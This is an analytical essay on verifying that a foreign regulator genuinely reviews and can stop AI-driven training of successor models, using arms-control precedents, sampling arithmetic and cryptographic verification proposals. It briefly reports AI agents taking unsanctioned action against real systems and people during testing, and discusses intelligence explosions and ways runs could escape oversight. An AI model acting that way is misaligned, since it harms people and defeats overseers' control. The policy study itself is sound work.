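# Verifying that another state's regulator genuinely reviews and restricts AI-driven training of successor models

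## What has to be confirmed, and what exists today

In arms control, verification means establishing whether another state keeps a promise. Suppose several states promise each other that no company may let AI systems train the next generation of models until the company's national regulator has approved the run. Each state would keep its own regulator but depend on the others' as well, because a dangerous model from one country can do harm in another, and a company that waits on a strict regulator loses ground to a rival whose regulator approves everything. Each government would therefore want to know whether the other states' regulators examine such training and can stop it.

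No agreement of this kind exists as of late 2026. No state appears to require such approval at home either, though a few have laws that come fairly close.

### Training that AI systems run

A developer trains a large AI model by running software on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers inside the model. Before and during this run, staff design the model, write code and test ideas in many smaller experiments. Successor training means training a new model to replace or surpass the developer's current one. It is AI-driven when AI systems, rather than people, do most of the designing, coding and experimenting.

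The latest figures on AI's role in AI development come from the developers themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In June, Anthropic said Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

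Whether Anthropic's development counts as AI-driven depends on how a regulator measures "most of the work." Measured by code written, it was already AI-driven in May 2026, but measured by research led, AI's share was about a quarter in August. An agreement would have to choose a measure, and inspectors would need a way to apply it inside a company.

States might want to approve such training beforehand because they usually exercise control when a product is released, and that release may never come. A developer can use a model that is good at AI research in-house to help develop its successor, without selling the model to anybody. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies and governments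 to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worry is a feedback loop, called an intelligence explosion in the literature, in which AI systems develop better successors, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

Timing also matters because a model acquires its capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Testing the finished model carries its own risks. The same paper reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute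 counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

This evidence does not show a consensus for licensing. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether regulatory "red lines" were a good idea, though almost all favoured measures that make companies more transparent. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The sample was also small and partly self-selecting. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through publications on self-improving AI. Still, some Chinese and Western scientists have called for prior approval. In a statement issued in Beijing, which Field and colleagues cite, they said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

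### Genuine review, and the case of State A and State B

Here, "the regulator" means the national body that can approve a training run, attach conditions to it or refuse it. The regulator keeps a review file for each run, containing the developer's application, the evidence, its own analysis, the decision and any conditions.

A review is genuine if the regulator examined the evidence, could have refused approval, and let the examination determine its decision. Rubber-stamping is approval that the regulator would have given whatever the evidence showed. Both definitions depend on what the regulator would have done if the evidence had been different. Suppose one regulator approves a safe run after three weeks of hard questions, and another approves the same run without reading the evidence. Their approval letters may be identical. The regulators differ in how they would have handled a dangerous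 run, but neither had one to review at the time.

In a hypothetical case, State A (the verifying state) is checking the regulator of State B (the host state). State B declares that its companies hold 200,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second at its peak. The size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP, and State B's law requires a review of any AI-driven successor training above 1e25 FLOP. State B's regulator reports 40 reviews and 40 approvals over the past year.

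The declared chips could together perform 2e20 FLOP per second at peak, enough to pass the threshold in 50,000 seconds, or about fourteen hours. No developer runs chips that efficiently, and no single run would use them all. But State B still has the capacity for many more than 40 large runs a year, so State A can't tell from the number 40 whether the regulator saw every large run.

The absence of refusals is just as hard to interpret. Developers in State B may talk to the regulator for months before they apply, dropping the plans that worry it and rewriting the rest, so that it receives only sound applications. Many competent licensing bodies work this way. The regulator may also be approving every application without real review. State A has only one year of figures, which are consistent with either explanation.

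### The five claims

To trust State B's regulator, State A has to test five separate claims. Each can fail while the other four hold.

1. Every covered run was submitted. A run that nobody submitted makes this false. A developer in State B might train a model in a data centre missing from the declaration, or cut one long run into pieces that each stay below 1e25 FLOP, or enter the work in its books as maintenance of an existing product. The regulator need not be in on it. All 40 reviews could be excellent while a forty-first run goes ahead without one.

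2. The regulator examined each submission. Here the failure is a file that nobody read. It may be a thick file, with test results and a signed analysis, and the analysis may repeat the developer's own summary with the company's name taken out. Bad faith is one explanation. Another is an office with six technical staff and a statutory deadline.

3. The examination determined the decision. An order from above makes this false. The staff may read every page, find a serious fault and write it down, after which a minister telephones and the approval goes out on Friday. Or they learn from experience that a minister will telephone, and stop writing faults down. This failure is awkward for State A because the reviewers' work is real, and real work makes a convincing file.

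4. The run carried out was the one approved. Suppose that the regulator approves 3e25 FLOP of training on condition that a person signs off each new round of experiments. The developer carries on to 9e25, or lets its AI agents choose the next round unsupervised. Some departure is ordinary, since developers restart runs and change settings as they learn. The agreement would have to fix how large a change calls for a new application; without that, State A could not tell a violation from a Tuesday.

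5. Refused runs did not happen. A developer that ignores a refusal makes this false, whether it trains openly, under another project name or on chips that it rents abroad. In State B the claim is true for an empty reason. The regulator refused nothing, so nobody had a refusal to ignore, and State A learns nothing about whether one would hold.

Strictly, rubber-stamping means approving a training run without reading the file or because someone higher up ordered it. Hidden runs, runs that differ from what was approved, and runs that go ahead despite a refusal are failures of restriction, and they can happen even when the regulator's reviews are honest. State A has to look for both kinds of failure, and in different places. For example, a regulator's files might show that an analyst's objection was removed between drafts, but they can't reveal a data centre the regulator doesn't know about.

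Nuclear inspectors make a related distinction between a correct declaration, whose contents are true, and a complete one, which contains everything it should. State B's figure of 40 reviews could be correct but badly incomplete.

### Rules in force in late 2026

Approval before training requires a developer to wait for a regulator's permission, which the regulator can refuse permanently. Several existing duties are easily confused with it. Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell an authority about a model or an accident but need not wait for an answer. Evaluation before release requires somebody to test the model, but only after training is over. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company followed the procedures it was supposed to follow.

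The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) that carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP, the same figure as State B's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or of learning that a model will pass it, so the notice can arrive during training. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

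State A would want a regulator in State B to have these powers. But the Act does not require developers to get permission before training a model. Its duties apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in its own laboratories abroad. It is also unclear whether the Commission would use its powers against a leading developer. Schwab and colleagues report analyst Anton Leicht's argument that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against such companies is politically fragile. If he is right, Europe faces a mild form of the order from above, in which officials could review a model but not be allowed to act on their findings.

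China also has an approval step, but it applies to public launch. Under interim rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the administration treats this filing as a condition of launch. The rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, which is where AI-driven successor training would take place. China's system shows a state holding companies back until officials agree. It is a weaker guide to how an outsider would check those officials, because the administration publishes lists of the services that passed, which have the same defect as State B's 40 approvals.

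No federal statute in the United States requires approval before training, and the binding rules on leading developers come from individual states. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, ten times State B's threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This last duty is the closest to covering successor training, because a model that helps build the next one is being used internally. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and the state cannot refuse permission in response. In a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues, researchers also found that the law has no duty to report near misses and no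 way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's preferred name for AI, and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at the companies. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as an accord to "self-police" AI development. No court can enforce it. An auditor with access to a company's training records could gather evidence useful to a regulator, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

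The law is less developed elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter in AI governance but host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were legally binding, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Several governments have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost all of these bodies lack the power to act on their findings.

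The survey is a working paper with data to 30 July 2026, and it deliberately leaves out the US and China. It counts provisions, so a sweeping statute and a minor clause can each add one to a total. Its finding about evaluation bodies is still directly relevant to the five claims. Such a body could assure State A that somebody competent had examined a run, but not that the examination determined anything, because no decision followed from it.

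A second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), reached a similar result. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led it, and many Chinese technology companies contributed. It assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. On this evidence, a state that sent inspectors abroad today would often find an office with a mandate but would have trouble finding the technical work that a review file should contain. The report also calls for states to coordinate verification so that they can check and compare each other's safety commitments. It does not represent any government, but the recommendation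 is notable because it comes from a Chinese-led group.

### The US–China dialogue

An agreement on successor training would mean little without the US and China, whose developers build most of the most capable models. Their governments took a first step at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", while Xi Jinping spoke at the White House of keeping AI always under human control,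 according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, before the next meeting expected the two governments to set up a way to notify each other of incidents rather than comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said even a hotline would need groundwork. Each government would first have to make its large companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Technical staff would have to run the hotline. State A and State B would need a more demanding version of this groundwork, because a government that does not hear about its companies' accidents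 is unlikely to hear about every training run.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported from his prepared remarks that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This is the item closest to regulatory review. If each side learned how the other tests models, it would have some idea of what a competent file ought to contain. But the exchange Bessent described includes no duty to use the methods and no right to check whether the other side uses them. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

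Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The dispute matters for verification as well as trade, because a company that rents chips in a third country can train a model without the training showing up in records of chips at home.

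Trump and Xi then met on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). An agreement that left every decision with national regulators might avoid the objection to "globalist" regulation. It would be harder to reconcile with his opposition to "anything to control or stifle SI", since a regulator that can refuse a training run controls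 AI by definition.

A day later, back in Washington, Trump sounded different. He told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but did not say what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way to check the commitment. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

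## Why a review is harder to verify than a stockpile

Suppose State B had promised to keep no more than 40 missiles, rather than to review training runs. State A could check this with a familiar routine. State B declares the number and location of its missiles. Inspectors attach a uniquely numbered tag to every missile and a seal to every container, so that nobody can swap a missile or open a container without leaving a mark. Any missile found without a tag, at any location, is a violation. On later visits, the inspectors pick some tag numbers at random, ask to see those missiles, and count everything else in the building.

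Much of this also applies to AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave, if the host lets them in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds plausible similarities between nuclear and AI verification, including national inventories of items with both civilian and military uses, secrets that need protecting, and well-resourced cheaters. It also expects states to be less willing to tolerate costly verification for AI, at least while AI security is a low priority for them.

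Chips are a kind of stockpile. An inspector could number State B's 40 review files and sample them the same way, but she would learn less from the sample.

### The arithmetic of a sample

Say 8 of the 40 declared missiles are dummies, and inspectors open 10 containers at random. The first container holds a real missile with probability 32/40. If it does, 31 of the remaining 39 are real, and so on down to the tenth. The chance of opening ten containers without finding a dummy is

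32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × … × 23/31 ≈ 0.076

so the inspectors find at least one dummy about 92% of the time. In general, with N items of which D are false, a sample of n finds at least one with probability 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. State B can do this sum as well, which is a good reason for it not to try.

Now suppose that 8 of State B's 40 review files are perfunctory because the staff just copied out the developer's summary and signed it. An inspector from State A draws 10 files. Her sample still has a 92% chance of containing at least one perfunctory file, but she also has to recognise it. Suppose she has a 50% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. She will find none if the sample contains no perfunctory files or if she misreads every one it contains.

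| Perfunctory files in her sample | Chance of drawing that many | Chance of missing them all | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 1 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 26.5% | 1/2 | 13.2% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 1/4 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 1/8 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 1/16 | 0.5% |
| 5 or more | 1.5% | 1/32 or less | under 0.1% |

The products add up to about 33%, so she has about a 67% chance of catching at least one perfunctory file. That chance falls to 41% if she recognises only one in four of them, and to 18% if she recognises one in ten.

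The recognition rate depends partly on whether the inspector has trained large models herself and how many days she gets per file. It also depends on how hard State B tries to fool her and what it shows her, because a lazy review is easier to spot in drafts and emails than in a polished final report. The rate also varies with the type of failure. If the staff did honest work and a minister overruled them by telephone, the final file may contain no sign of it, and her recognition rate for that failure could be close to zero.

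Missile inspectors can also be fooled by a good dummy if they only look at it briefly. But they can weigh the object, measure it or test it for radiation, and both sides interpret the results the same way.

Forty files are few enough for State A to read them all, but doing so may not help much. With a recognition rate of one half and independent errors, the chance of missing all eight perfunctory files would drop to 1 in 256. But eight such files from one office probably share authors and a template, so an inspector who misses one is likely to miss the rest. In the extreme case, she recognizes either all of them or none, and reading all forty files gives her a 50% chance of catching any, barely better than the 46% she would have had with ten.

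State B may not need to exempt as many as eight runs from proper review. If its regulator examines 39 runs properly and simply approves the one that matters, the inspector's sample of ten has a one-in-four chance of including that file, and her overall chance of spotting the problem is one in eight. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper on checking rules for large-scale AI, note that sampling in general has this weakness, because small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise.

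False alarms make verification harder still. Suppose the inspector also mistakes one genuine file in ten for a perfunctory one, perhaps because a good reviewer wrote tersely. If all of State B's reviews are genuine, an inspector who samples ten will still make at least one accusation about 65% of the time. If eight of the forty are perfunctory, that rises to about 87%. A single accusation therefore does little to separate an honest State B from a dishonest one, and is much weaker evidence than a missing missile.

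### Where the difficulty comes from

Whether a missile is in a bunker is a question of fact, but State B's regulator has to judge whether the risk of letting certain AI systems design and train their successor is low enough to accept. Two competent regulators can read the same evidence and disagree. If the inspector would have refused a run that State B's regulator approved, the regulator may have rubber-stamped it, or may have reviewed it properly and judged the risk differently.

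The inspector could narrow this gap if the two states had agreed how much evidence is enough for approval, but no such standard exists. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages. Baker and colleagues treat writing good technical rules as an unsolved problem and leave it outside their scope. They point out that a verifier might prove a model scored below some figure on a risk test and still need a separate analysis to know whether the rule addresses the original concern. Without a standard, the inspector can say only that she would have asked for more evidence, not that the file falls short.

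The inspected state also writes the evidence. State B builds missiles to use them, but its officials write a review file knowing that an inspector may read it. Once they learn that State A looks for test results, long analyses and an occasional dissenting memo, they can supply all of these. AI systems can produce 300 pages of plausible analysis overnight, while a convincing dummy missile requires at least some metal.

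Normally a developer wants to train and its regulator wants to avoid a disaster, so they describe the same run from opposing positions, and an outsider who compares their papers may catch a lie. A race between states weakens this protection. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both the US and China appeared to be backing away from stricter proposals on large-scale AI for fear of falling behind each other. A regulator in such a country can lean towards approval without being corrupt, because its staff know what their ministers hope to hear. For State A's purposes, the developer's application and the regulator's analysis may then come from a single interested party.

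State A also has few cases to learn from. Forty reviews a year, perhaps from four or five developers, are not enough to show what a normal review looks like, especially when each generation of models raises new questions and a file that seemed careful last year may look careless this year. Scher and Thiergart warn that if AI systems start to contribute heavily to research, progress could become so fast that verification methods designed beforehand no longer work. An agreed standard of evidence could become outdated in the same way, and AI-driven successor training is the activity most likely to cause this.

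When an official reads a safety analysis and changes her mind, her decision leaves no physical trace that State A could look for from outside. Stockpiles are easier to observe. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how the great powers limited battleships between the world wars without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspaper readers could follow its progress. A cluster of AI chips is much easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes, and think this is too little to reveal a secret site. Still, the cluster draws power and somebody has to deliver the chips, so State A has some physical evidence to look for.

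Finally, counting missiles only requires observing what exists, but whether a review was genuine depends on how the regulator would have treated worse evidence, which State A cannot observe.

### What State B gives away by opening its files

More access would help with several of these difficulties, because the inspector could read drafts, question staff and ask the developer for the raw test results. But State B has reasons to refuse this access even if its regulator is honest. Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman, give the best-known account of those reasons.

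States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, 2.2% of world output, although rivals could often save money by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can always let in enough inspectors to make cheating visible. They argue that the obstacle is that inspectors would also see things they didn't come to inspect.

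Their model happens to use the same letters as the case here. State B may start a secret arms programme and State A may monitor it. In each period the programme succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. S is the value that a deal creates for the two sides compared with its collapse, G is what B would gain from having the new arms rather than suffering the punishment for cheating, and k is the cost of the programme. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, B will keep a deal only if

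[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the value at stake in the deal, multiplied by the chance that A finds out B is cheating, either because monitoring works or because B succeeds and reveals its new strength. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The inequality holds only if τ reaches some minimum, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This minimum rises with how fast B could arm and how much it would gain.

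Monitoring may also teach A things that would help it in a conflict. Above some maximum value of τ, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so B will not accept a τ that high. This limit is the security requirement, and a deal is possible only if the minimum τ lies below it. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the model would have no maximum and the two sides could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

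Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss a violation but never falsely reports one. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a higher rate makes deals harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. Monitoring based on review files is likely to have the higher rate, as the 65% figure above suggests.

In Iraq in the 1990s, the office charged with hiding the country's weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors could not examine one without learning about the other. The US was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. State A could likewise mistake State B's refusal to hand over a file for a sign of guilt.

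Britain's Admiralty opposed arms inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks had fallen, what the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Review files could expose similar weaknesses, such as that State B's best developer is a year behind or that its regulator has six technical staff. State B may prefer to keep its rivals from learning this.

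The secrets in a review file are unusually valuable. To judge whether AI systems can safely train a successor, a regulator needs to know how the developer trains, what the AI agents may do unsupervised, which tests went badly and where the safeguards are weak. A rival could use the training details to catch up and the weaknesses in the safeguards to attack. According to Baker and colleagues, a declaration of which chips a company owns is not very sensitive, and the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A declaration of how the company uses its chips is more sensitive because it contains the company's model weights and algorithms, which are the core of its business.

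*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI, adds two tests from related work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. An inspector has to see more when a forbidden use of a technology is harder to distinguish from a permitted one, and she will see more secrets when the technology is more closely integrated with other activities. Review files pose both problems. A perfunctory file resembles a genuine one, so she has to read closely, and the passages that would show her whether the regulator thought about the case often describe the developer's methods. Suppose the regulator accepted a claim that a new technique makes human supervision of the AI agents unnecessary. If State B blacks out the technique, the inspector can't tell whether accepting the claim was reasonable.

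States have sometimes found a way round this. In the early 1980s the US proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The later proposal limited the most intrusive inspections to one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Both sides came to see the risk as tolerable and signed the treaty in 1987. Nobody has an equivalent sensor that could show whether a review was genuine or perfunctory without revealing anything else in the files.

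A third party could read the files and report only its verdict. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but both states would have to trust the third party to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows why that trust is hard to establish. Other factors also affect whether states reach a deal. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between enemies, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

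### Whether digital things are harder to verify than physical ones

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They reject the common view that digital verification is harder than physical verification, citing the internet, where strangers use cryptography every day to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. They also criticise earlier pessimists, including Vaynman and Volpe, for overlooking technology that can prove compliance without exposing secrets.

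The proposal relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. The developer hands over the string and keeps the file. If it later produces the file, anybody can check that the two match, so the developer cannot substitute another version without being detected. Hardware in the developer's data centre would produce commitments to the code, data and models in each run. That hardware could be a security feature already built into some leading AI chips, or new devices attached to the network. The developer would then load the files into a neutral data centre that both states had built and inspected. Software there would confirm that the files match the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results, so State A would learn whether the run obeyed the rules and, ideally, nothing more.

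Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say "a few years". Their rating uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres at little cost.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. It predicts that military AI will be even harder to verify than biological weapons, whose treaty has no formal verification system, because software is intangible, develops quickly, depends on complex supply chains and is hard to sort into civilian and military uses. Harack and colleagues partly agree, since they foresee only limited verifiability for AI-enabled weapons even after five years. They are optimistic about data centres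 because the software there has to run on chips that inspectors can find and count.

The optimists have the stronger argument about data centres, but it relies on equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues, who are also fairly optimistic, expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based and network-based methods until research has made substantial progress.

Some of this would help State A verify a regulator's judgement, but it is less clear how much. State B's regulator could send State A a commitment to each draft of a review on the day it was written, so that nobody could improve the file before an inspection. The neutral data centre could confirm that the test results in the file came from the right model, and could help match runs with approvals. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that honestly declares what it is doing and hopes the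 verifier won't notice that it lacked a required approval. These measures would do a good deal to help State A verify the first and fourth of the five claims, that developers submitted every covered run and that they carried out the run the regulator approved.

But a commitment proves only that the analysis was not altered later, and the analysis may have been perfunctory from the start. It cannot show that an official weighed the results or that no minister intervened. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this limit by excluding agreements that are solely about mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, because claims about these cannot be verified. They also observe that a state can show others its laws, and even its enforcement actions, but would have great difficulty proving that it took no hidden action to countermand them. A secret order to approve a dangerous training run would be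 one such action.

Their case for human inspectors has a similar limit. They argue that an inspector who walks through a data centre is unlikely to learn much that is secret, because she can see only the building, the machines and the cables, which are what she came to check. At the regulator's office, she would have to read the review files, which contain the secrets. They also propose a separate role, the assessor, who would judge compliance from code, data and models inside a tightly controlled facility. An assessor might read review files there too, which would protect the secrets better, but she would still have to recognise when a file recorded only a perfunctory review.

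The two states could make verification easier by replacing some of the judgement with rules. Suppose their agreement obliged every regulator to refuse a run if the model directing it scores above a fixed level on a test of, say, evading human oversight. State A could then have the neutral data centre repeat the test and compare the result with the regulator's decision. That part of the review would be a computation, so the optimism of Harack and colleagues would apply to it. But a fixed rule catches only the dangers its drafters thought of, and developers would learn to train models that pass. A sensible agreement would probably use such rules as a minimum and leave the regulator free to refuse more runs. State A could then verify compliance with the minimum fairly well, but it could verify how the regulator used its remaining discretion much less well.

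### Safety cases

Prior approval would probably involve a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer makes the case before it develops or deploys the system. Scher and Thiergart list four kinds of argument that a safety case may contain: the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, it will behave well although it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. With AI-driven training, the last could mean that one AI system's assurance helps get the next one approved.

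Scher and Thiergart say that ideal international coordination might restrict dangerous development on the basis of approved safety cases. But most of their report is about a simpler goal, verifying that nobody trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computation, which they use as a proxy for risk. They call approval of safety cases "a difficult goal to discuss" while the understanding of AI safety remains underdeveloped. They do not call safety cases unverifiable, but they preferred to count operations even though they assumed strong political will on all sides. State B's threshold of 1e25 FLOP is a similar proxy. It determines which runs the regulator examines but doesn't define a good examination.

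The paper's appendix outlines how states could verify that a developer follows its safety case. Developers have reasons to depart from one, since the promised experiments and monitoring cost money and a case that covers only internal research rules out other lucrative uses. To check the training, a verifier could repeat parts of it and compare the results with what the developer declared. It could also repeat the experiments cited in the case, or rely on a log that nobody can alter afterwards. If the case depends on software that screens the model's outputs, the developer could keep the model in a few secure data centres where the verifier can confirm that the screening is running. The verifier would also have to check that no other large training was happening outside the safety case, by accounting for chips and, where that fails, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Most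 of this technology is immature, so states in a hurry would have to let inspectors read the developer's code directly, which carries the greatest risk of exposing secrets.

Scher and Thiergart expect the approach to work if the technology arrives. It would verify that the developer did what it promised in the safety case. In their sketch, an international body approves or rejects the case, so no state has to ask whether another state's regulator judged it honestly. States would still have to ask that under an agreement that leaves approval to national regulators. Scher and Thiergart add that somebody still has to make sure the safety cases are good. If State B's regulator approved a case it should have rejected, the developer could follow that case to the letter and every repeated calculation would come out right.

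## Auditing another state's regulator: the method and its record

State A could check State B's training runs directly, audit State B's regulator and rely on it to control the developers, or do both.

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification from indirect verification, which goes through the host state's regulator. They expect the verifying state to prefer direct checks, which give it more reliable information. The host state is likely to prefer indirect ones, because its regulator can then keep foreign inspectors away from its most valuable secrets. They do not choose between the two.

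Direct checks on State B's chips would help verify three of the five claims: that developers submitted every run, trained what the regulator had approved, and obeyed refusals. State A would have to audit the regulator to learn whether anybody read the applications and whether reading them affected the decision.

Without the audit, State A's own experts would have to judge whether each of State B's training runs was safe. That would make them a second regulator of State B's companies, which leaving decisions to national regulators is meant to avoid.

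The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is the usual model for direct verification, but in practice it also audits the state's own system. Its standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, requires a state to keep accounts of its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors then check those accounts with independent measurements, and can measure less where the national system works well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, so they are a weaker precedent for an arrangement between two great powers.

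### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed jurisdictional certification, in which a new International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies or projects. It would check whether a state had put international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those states.

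Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, and each government would rather leave the job to another. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a state to write both trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Exclusion would then happen by default, and governments would have to organise to stop it. They admit that the departure of a few large markets could set off a chain of departures.

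Each state would run three kinds of domestic licensing. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than, for example, 1e24 FLOP, a tenth of State B's threshold, and would have to describe the project to the regulator before starting. Companies that train large models would also need a licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed projects. The scheme excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so State A could not learn from a certificate what State B's defence ministry was training.

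The main reason to certify states is secrecy, since only the home regulator would see how the leading developers build their models. Smaller states could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them, which would be cheaper and perhaps more convincing. To illustrate why it might be more convincing, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who remarked that people would put less faith in a lift if the sign said the owner of the house had inspected it. His remark also counts against the rest of the proposal, because the states with the most dangerous models would be inspecting their own developers.

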